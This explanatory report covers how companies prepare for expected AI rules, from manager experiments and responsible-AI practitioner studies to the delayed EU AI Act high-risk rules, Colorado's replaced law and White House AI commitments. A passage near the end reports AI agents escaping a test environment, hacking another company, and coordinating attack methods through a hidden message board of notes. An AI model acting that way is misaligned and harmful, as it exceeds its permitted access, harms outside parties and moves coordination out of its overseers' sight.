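The GDPR worked best where its text was specific. It lists what a privacy policy must contain, and the policies that Linden and colleagues collected a year after the deadline were still somewhat better than the old ones. It is less clear about when a company needs consent to track someone, and on that question companies mostly watched each other and waited to see what regulators would punish.

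## How managers and AI practitioners respond to expected AI rules

Some researchers have studied how companies privately prepare for AI rules by describing possible rules to managers and asking what they would do. Others have interviewed the people whose job is to make AI systems fair, safe or transparent. Both methods rely mostly on what people say about themselves, and records of what companies did are scarce.

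### An experiment with 1,245 American managers

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reported an online experiment from August 2019. The same four researchers later published the results on ethics and AI use in a law and economics journal, as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022). They recruited participants through a commercial survey panel and kept 1,245 of 2,610 responses, mainly excluding people who were not managers or whose business had fewer than 50 employees. The remaining managers worked in health care, retail and wholesale, or automotive and transportation. Only a third were men, so the sample was not representative of American managers.

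Every manager read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting from it. The control group then read that companies would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. Each of the other four groups instead read about one kind of regulation:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies disclose how their AI systems worked and report the effects on safety, bias and privacy
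- the federal agency that regulates the manager's own industry
- existing law on negligence and employment discrimination
- California's new privacy law, which would take effect in January 2020

The control group read about similar ethical concerns, so any difference between the groups probably came from the mention of law rather than from a general reminder about ethics.

| What managers read about | Planned uses of AI | Share of AI budget for strategy | Issues they rated as more important |
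|---|---|---|---|
| The AI bill | Down 16% | Up 3.0 points | Safety |
| Their industry's regulator | No clear change | Up 2.2 points | Safety, bias, transparency |
| Existing law | Down by a similar amount | Up 2.7 points | Safety, privacy |
| California's privacy law | Down, but only after statistical adjustment | No clear change | Safety, privacy |

Managers planned to use AI in an average of 3.4 business processes the following year and to spend about 15 percent of their AI budget on strategy. Only the bill's effect on the strategy share was clearly statistically significant. The total AI budget did not clearly change, so the extra money for strategy would have come mainly from training employees and buying AI from vendors. Managers who read about existing law or the privacy law also planned to hire more managers. A company that followed these plans would have more people in charge of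 AI but fewer employees trained to use it, making it less ready for the AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act.

The experiment is limited evidence of how managers respond to expected rules. Reminding managers of existing laws reduced their planned AI use about as much as telling them about the bill did, so they may have been reacting to the thought of lawsuits rather than the prospect of a new rule. Most of the texts about new rules also gave 2020 as the start date so that managers would not assume different dates, which removed much of the uncertainty companies face in practice. The bill was still only a proposal in 2022.

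The fall in planned AI use came mainly from firms with less than $10 million in annual revenue. But the real bill would have covered only companies that took in at least $50 million a year or held personal information on more than a million consumers, so many of the managers who reacted most strongly worked at firms it would not have covered.

Results also varied by industry. Retail managers cut their planned uses of AI by 23 to 28 percent whichever text they read, while managers in the automotive group showed no clear reduction after reading any of the texts. Their regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was trying to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, which may have made them less worried. The automotive group was also the smallest, at under a fifth of the sample, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

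The main results cover 22 outcomes for each of four texts, or 88 comparisons. About four of these would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance even if the texts had no effect. The increase in concern about safety is more convincing than most of the other results because it appeared with all four texts, although all four comparisons used the same control group. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* also acknowledges that it measured what managers intended to do, not what they did.

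Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest later study, *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Weisstanner and van Kersbergen, 2025), gave managers of Danish firms information about AI's economic effects and its regulation. The managers expressed somewhat more concern about AI, but their policy views did not change significantly. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) showed some of its 2,000 American and British managers a video about AI displacing workers. The video greatly reduced how much they intended to use AI. Managers may therefore become cautious after many kinds of worrying news, not only news about regulation.

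A survey can sometimes predict what firms later do. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff told German firms about AI's productivity gains. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. A similar follow-up study using information about expected regulation would show whether managers carry out the plans they reported in 2019.

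### How staff use an expected law to win a budget

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, found that practitioners cite expected laws to get funding. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI is the industry's term for work on issues such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases and followed citations, then read every paper without using generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are not reviewing it as outsiders.

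More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff described understaffed teams and deadlines too short for proper tests. An expected law helps them because they can present a bias test as a condition of selling in a regulated market. Executives might otherwise see the test as one employee's ethical preference. Deng and colleagues found that this works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, whose warnings already get attention and funding.

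Staff's other arguments for responsible AI also have weaknesses. Some tell executives that it protects the company's reputation and long-term profits, which can reduce the work to a branding exercise. Customer requests can persuade executives, but staff can't cite them until customers make them. An argument based on a legal deadline loses force if lawmakers move the deadline, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI.

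Responsible AI work has become more formal. In studies before 2023, developers often tested for bias only after a public incident, or noticed it by chance. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, regular testing procedures, steering committees and written internal policies. At some companies, good documentation counts toward employees' performance targets. Some practitioners worked with people who had helped draft the EU AI Act so that their tools would fit the law.

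Deng and colleagues conclude that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to create such policies and jobs before anyone enforces a rule. The 11 studies they cite in their main discussion of regulation as a way to win resources cover both expected laws and existing ones, such as the GDPR and financial rules. Generative AI and much more public attention arrived in the same years, so it is unclear how much smaller the budgets would have been without the expected laws.

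Later studies may also look more encouraging because researchers could by then interview people in the new specialist jobs. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought AI ethics had become more important, though this was their impression rather than a count of staff or money.

### When the new roles have little power

In finance, health care and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing. But they rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised.

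Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was turning into box-checking because they lacked time and money. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A few companies have set up algorithm review boards, modeled on the ethics boards that approve medical research, but these often lack clear authority or a place in the development process.

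Deng and colleagues warn that the new jobs, committees and documents can become symbolic compliance if they do not affect product decisions. They compare these measures to the equal-opportunity offices that Edelman studied, and think a similar pattern may already be emerging in AI. If regulators accept a review board as proof of care without checking its powers, that will be a case of legal endogeneity in AI. The interviews can't be used to estimate how common powerless boards are, because the researchers did not choose companies at random.

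### Rules that engineers cannot apply

More than 100 of the studies found that responsible AI policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract to use in everyday work. This was true of both companies' own policies and outside rules. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, Jacques Bughin found that companies struggled to apply guidelines from the big technology firms, largely because these did not match the stages of building an AI system.

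An engineer whose company requires a "fair" hiring model has to decide how to measure fairness. One common measure compares how often the model selects people from each group, and another compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group. A model can pass one and fail the other, and many practitioners in the studies did not understand such differences. A policy that only requires fairness therefore leaves the choice of measure to an engineer who may not know how to make it.

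This complicates Bamberger and Mulligan's finding that privacy officers had more influence where the law was open-ended. A vague AI rule may help a specialist get a budget while leaving engineers with nothing they can build or test. Deng and colleagues recommend that lawmakers tie duties to specific stages of development and require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. They also want rules that regulators can update as the technology changes.

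These proposals are reasonable, but the reviewed studies can't show whether they would work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how people understand their work, but they can't show whether a rule made an AI system less biased or less dangerous.

Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI that predict things such as a patient's risk of disease. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because their fast, high-stakes work may create different pressures. Safety staff there might have more influence than their counterparts at a bank, since the public watches these companies closely, or they might face stronger pressure to release a model on time. Researchers cannot tell which is true from interviews at other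 kinds of company.

### What the records of hiring and disclosure add

No survey with a sound sample seems to have measured how company spending or staffing changed as an AI law became more likely. Job advertisements could help because they record decisions to hire. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analyzed American advertisements for privacy jobs and found that the topic of legal oversight of AI accounted for 1.7 percent. This shows some demand, but data from a single point in time can't show whether expected laws have increased it.

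The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies worldwide. Among those that cited the EU AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47 percent had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The Act therefore influenced company disclosures well beyond Europe before its toughest rules applied.

Two small studies found that companies had done little to prepare for the AI Act. In interviews for *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), 10 of 11 participants either did not know the Act or had taken no specific measures to comply with it. In a survey of 15 people for *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), most said their organizations were still at an early stage of preparing for the Act and relied mainly on manual checklists. About half spent less than 10 hours a month checking their projects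 against legal obligations, including the GDPR.

Both samples are far too small to represent companies in general, and the first study was about energy and the environment, not legal compliance. Still, they suggest caution about the 161 studies, because researchers who study responsible AI tend to interview people who already do that work or care about it. A company without such employees may have nobody to notice a coming law or ask for money because of it.

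## Preparing for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which were then postponed

Websites preparing for the GDPR could rely on its start date, though many still waited until the last month. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, also set a start date for its rules on high-risk AI systems, 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed the rules for hiring, credit and similar systems to December 2027. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money, with little technical detail to work from, on rules that did not yet bind their competitors.

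### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as robots that assist surgeons, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. These uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to delay the rules.

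Under the Act's high-risk rules, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep records, tell employers how the system works, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Before selling the software, the company must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements. But the Act does not specify how accurate a ranking must be or which test for bias is good enough.

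EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes Gornet and Maxwell's finding that in other product areas the presumption "renders any other means of achieving compliance more costly and time-consuming".

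### Why the details were missing

In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the AI standards. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). In January 2026, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) still described the specifications companies had to meet as partly undefined.

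Some companies could not be sure whether the rules covered them. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Many member states had also missed an August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and was published in July 2026. It deals mainly with one article of the Act, Article 17, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that the publication "changes everything". The Commission's listing of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about ten weeks after the original compliance deadline, and the other standards for high-risk systems were still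 in development in October.

To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if it did well in consultation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee leaves comments from the consultation for the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is out. A company that adopts the first version can therefore expect a revision.

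Courts have held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the committees that write them help decide what the Act means in practice. Companies' experts sit on these committees, which gives industry a more direct influence than in the legal endogeneity Edelman described, where employers' practices entered the law only after judges had come to accept them. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed for more openness in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

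### How companies guessed

The Commission invited companies to join the AI Pact, a voluntary program whose signatories pledge to meet some of the Act's requirements before those requirements take effect. In September 2025, it surveyed signatories and received 44 responses, about half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Three quarters of those who answered a question about obstacles named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and just over half named the late standards. The survey covered costs and difficulties, so it doesn't show whether signatories kept their pledges.

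Other companies sought certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, which came out in December 2023, before the Act was final. Outside auditors could certify companies against it straight away. The European standard has a narrower purpose. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes it as "home-grown" and aimed at Article 17, which sets out what a provider's quality management system must contain.

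| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Any organization that develops or uses AI | Companies that put high-risk systems on the EU market |
| Purpose | Managing AI in line with the organization's own objectives | Meeting the Act's requirements |
| Presumption of conformity | None | For the requirements it covers, since October 2026 |

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should already have assigned responsibilities, assessed its AI risks, set controls on data and kept records of how it builds systems. Article 17 requires all of these, so the company should be able to reuse much of that work. It would still need procedures specific to the Act, such as those for conformity assessment, monitoring each system after its sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

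Companies could also work from drafts. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), from the industry group European AI Forum, argued that better access to near-final drafts, marked as subject to change, would let companies adapt sooner. Many firms seem to have used simpler methods, such as manual checklists. In the small survey for *From Obligation to Specification*, most respondents considered the Act highly important, but few of their organizations had fully implemented their policies.

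### How the EU moved the dates

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not fit these records. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

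*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules, although the Commission had wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards and other support. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, which together threatened to make compliance much more expensive.

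While lawmakers negotiated, companies had to plan for both the August deadline and its possible postponement. In spring 2026, the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* said the amendment might postpone the deadline if lawmakers adopted it in time. A company that needed six months to prepare had to decide by February, four months before Parliament's vote, whether to start.

Industry had lobbied for more time, and the European AI Forum asked for at least 12 to 24 months. In a Commission consultation, 77.5 percent of companies developing AI named the timetable as their main difficulty. In the AI Pact survey, 20 percent of respondents estimated that complying without standards or similar tools would cost at least 80 percent more, and another 27 percent put the increase at 20 to 50 percent. Those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so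 the 20 percent were three or six companies.

Consumer associations, other campaign groups and some standards bodies opposed delaying the rules, arguing that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) objected for a different reason, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment postponed them without fixing this.

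By mid-2026 the case for delay was strong, because it was unfair to expect companies to prove conformity without standards or, in some countries, a working authority. But standards bodies and governments had caused the problem by missing their own deadlines, and companies that had kept to the timetable bore part of the burden.

### Who lost by preparing early?

Nobody knows how much early preparation cost. The Commission's 2021 assessment put the theoretical maximum cost at around €10,000 for a company that provides high-risk AI and follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. In 2025, Commission staff acknowledged that there were no reliable calculations because most of the rules did not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a higher estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for each system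 already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, but does not name the source document.

The lack of standards probably made preparing early more expensive than preparing late. If preparing one system would cost €10,000 with standards and 80 percent more without them, a company that prepared early would pay €18,000. A rival that waited for the standards would save €8,000 per system and could spend the money later. These sums are small for a large company but could matter to a small one with several products.

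The amendment changed some duties as well as when they apply, so how much of the early work is still useful depends on which duty it was meant to satisfy.

| Early work | What the amendment did | What the work is worth now |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and documentation for hiring or credit systems | Kept the main duties but delayed them by 16 months | Most should carry over, though standards may require changes |
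| Training staff to a "sufficient" level of AI literacy | Required only measures to support AI literacy | May go beyond what the law requires |
| A full quality management system at a small or medium-sized company | Let all such companies use a simplified version, previously reserved for the very smallest | May be more than the company needs |
| Safety work on AI in machinery | Moved the rules into machinery law, with matching requirements due by August 2028 | Much of it should carry over |
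| Marking AI-generated images, audio, video and text | Kept the August 2026 date for new systems and gave existing ones until December 2026 | Useful almost immediately |

AI literacy is the clearest example of companies spending money without knowing what level would satisfy the law. The duty had applied since February 2025. In the AI Pact survey, 54 percent of respondents said this uncertainty had added to their costs, although they had been training staff before the law required it. About a sixth put the extra cost at up to €50,000 a year. The amended Act makes clear that companies do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

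A supplier that finished its compliance documentation early could still use it to win customers in 2026, whatever happened to the deadline. Mills reports that contracts with AI suppliers increasingly include promises of compliance and that buyers ask for evidence of it. Staff training and better testing may also have been worthwhile apart from compliance.

There is little evidence on whether companies paused their preparations after the delay. The surveys described above mostly show how little they had done beforehand. Law firms urged clients to continue. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) told companies to keep planning for the new deadlines, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned against treating the amendment as a broad pause. Law firms earn money from compliance work, but the warning was sound,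 because a company that stopped all its AI Act work in July 2026 could have missed the duty to mark AI-generated content, which applied to new systems a few days later. The Act's rules for general-purpose models also stayed in force.

### Colorado changed the duties as well as the date

In May 2024, Colorado passed what lawyers described as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a law replacing it.

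Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act after worries about overregulation grew. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links those worries partly to the EU's plan to delay its own rules. One government's delay may so make another's more likely, although Goodwin also mentions the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

The comparison below draws on Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

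| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make important decisions or are a "substantial factor" in them | Those that "materially influence" important decisions |
| Internal governance | Risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments | Neither required |
| Other duties | Reasonable care | Transparency, disclosure and recordkeeping |
| Detailed state rules | Optional | Mandatory |
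| Start date | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A company that prepared early for Colorado's law probably wasted more effort than one that prepared for the AI Act, because the EU mostly delayed its requirements, while Colorado dropped the ones that took the most internal work. An employer that had already written an impact assessment for its hiring software no longer needed one under state law. It instead had to tell rejected applicants within 30 days what part the software had played, according to CFO Dive.

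Work on an inventory of AI systems was less likely to be wasted. Shook, Hardy & Bacon suggest keeping one under the new law, because a company cannot notify people about a tool it does not know it is using. The inventory also helps a company work out which of its systems are high-risk under the AI Act.

Colorado's new date is also uncertain. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state still has to write the detailed rules, so companies are again preparing for duties it has not fully defined.

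### Will companies believe the next deadline?

The amended AI Act directs the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays. The timetable is tight. The draft standards for risk management and cybersecurity went out for consultation only in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*. The standard for logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, is due on 30 May 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*.

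EN 18286 was listed in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before 2 December 2027. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after their sale is not due until 2 September. If the standard or the guidance is late, companies will be able to make the same case for delay that succeeded in 2026.

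A company that expects another postponement has good reason to wait, just as a lower chance of a rule favored waiting in the earlier timing illustration. The effect should be weaker here because a delayed rule still arrives. But if many companies wait, few will be ready, and lawmakers will hear again that the date is unrealistic, which could make another postponement more likely. No study seems to have measured whether companies now take EU deadlines less seriously.

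Companies also have reasons to take the new date seriously. It is fixed in law, the first standard is already in use, and a second delay would be harder to defend after a promise to avoid one. A company that counts on another postponement and doesn't get it may have to take a hiring or credit system off the market until it complies.

The amended Act gives companies another way to put off compliance. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify their hiring and credit systems for this exemption. The exemption will not last long for software that changes often, but companies can use it whether or not they prepared for the rules.

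## The AI companies' commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2026

American frontier AI companies made public promises to the White House, first under President Biden in 2023 and again under President Trump in 2026. They had no federal AI statute to prepare for, unlike companies preparing for the AI Act, which had a text to work from even when its dates changed.

### Eight promises to keep until a law arrived

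Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

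The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the promises did not cover a new model that was slightly weaker. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so the promises could also apply to new models from companies behind the leaders.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies met them. The table gives one example for each commitment. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

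| Commitment | Example of what the researchers looked for | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, inside and outside the company | Tests covering all the risks the commitment names | 2 |
| Share information about risks | Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Protect model weights | A program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | A reward scheme of some kind | 8 |
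| Help people identify AI-generated images and audio | All four indicators | 14, of which 8 made no such models |
| Report publicly on models | A description of what the model can do | 16 |
| Research risks to society | A safety team with real resources or authority | 2 |
| Help to meet society's greatest challenges | Programs to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

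Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vaguely worded and included no test for whether a company had kept them.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Even the companies' documents differed widely, although all of the companies had signed the same text.

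The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but it could not have been above 21 percent, because only five companies scored anything and none met all three indicators.

Every company described its model's capabilities, which also helps sell the model. But OpenAI, the top scorer, got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority, for example by making safety assessments part of the pre-launch process. The equal-opportunity officers in Krieger and colleagues' research often lacked this kind of authority.

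A company could have kept its promise and still scored zero, because undisclosed work earned no credit. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. This limitation matters most for model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defenses could help a thief. The 17 percent figure is better evidence that outsiders could not check the promise than that companies left their models unprotected.

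Other choices inflated the scores. The eight companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for labeling AI-generated content. Without those points, the average would be about 50 percent. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta, for instance, earned the child-protection point for partnering with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

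### Did signing change anything?

The study can't show what companies would have done without the commitments, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. King and Lenox had both kinds of comparison when they studied Responsible Care.

The order in which companies signed gives a reason to doubt that the commitments changed their behavior, since companies that already planned to do this work would have had the least to lose by signing. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The later group had two months less to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, also took the top six places.

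Some of the work may still have followed from the pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models for risk assessments. After a year, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Neither study could separate the effect of the pledge from that of public attention, customers' demands or the expectation of a law.

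Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments define what counts as keeping them, fit the kind of company that signs, and require evidence the public can check. They suggested that each company issue a report six months after signing, which could also explain what the company had changed because of its commitments.

### A one-page accord after a hack

By September 2026, actual security breaches had given AI companies a reason to make a new pledge. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May. Agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared partial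 methods of attack and divided up the work. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during tests.

In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that several technology executives had called for regulation, but that Congress was divided and Trump opposed regulation. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created a safety board with enforceable standards, given the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, and required companies to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as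 AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

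Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
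- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. The document adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that the companies will follow the steps whether or not this happens.

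According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that the models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. This is an odd argument for the agreement, because its third layer has outsiders inspect the controls.

### The first deadlines

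The accord had no public timetable for two months. The administration's Super Intelligence task force then met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX instead of xAI among the six companies.

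These dates make the 2026 accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. They are not yet evidence of safer models. Awkwardly, companies are also to choose their auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors will assess.

### The review that companies can decline

In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a separate government program for reviewing models before release. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, the program was nearly complete by late July, but it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the program was truly voluntary. The companies invited to the White House on 4 August agreed to the program.

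The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan pieced together its contents from people familiar with the process and other news reports. A developer may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The program covers closed models, which developers don't offer for download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using tests that may be classified.

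Companies have some reason to treat the review as compulsory. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime." Developers of open models, which the program appears to leave out, fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. If they are right, a closed-model company that skipped the review could lose sales, even though no law requires the review.

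A company that submits a model may also have to delay the release by a month, and its own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. A company that repeatedly accepted those terms would be changing its conduct as well as its documents. But outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, so they can't tell when a company has declined a review. Companies were willing to agree in August when they met with the president's officials, but it is still unknown how they will behave when a review would delay an important release.

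Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the program, and companies that weren't briefed can't copy its practices. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight of AI belonged in a civilian agency where people could see and question it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies would not work.

### Were the 2026 promises better?

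| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies over a year | 6 companies on one day |
| Precision | Eight topics, with no test for success | Four layers, with deadlines added in December |
| Verification | No monitoring | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Public reporting | Models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Not among the four layers |
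| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None announced |

The accord's main improvement is verification. Nobody was responsible for checking the 2023 promises, and academics made the first comprehensive assessment of them using public documents. Under the accord, an auditor can inspect the company from the inside.

The auditor's test could still be weak. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended." A company that intends to monitor only a small share of what its agents do could pass by doing so reliably. ISO 14001 has a similar gap because it does not require any cut in pollution. The January standards could close this gap in the audit by specifying how strong the controls must be.

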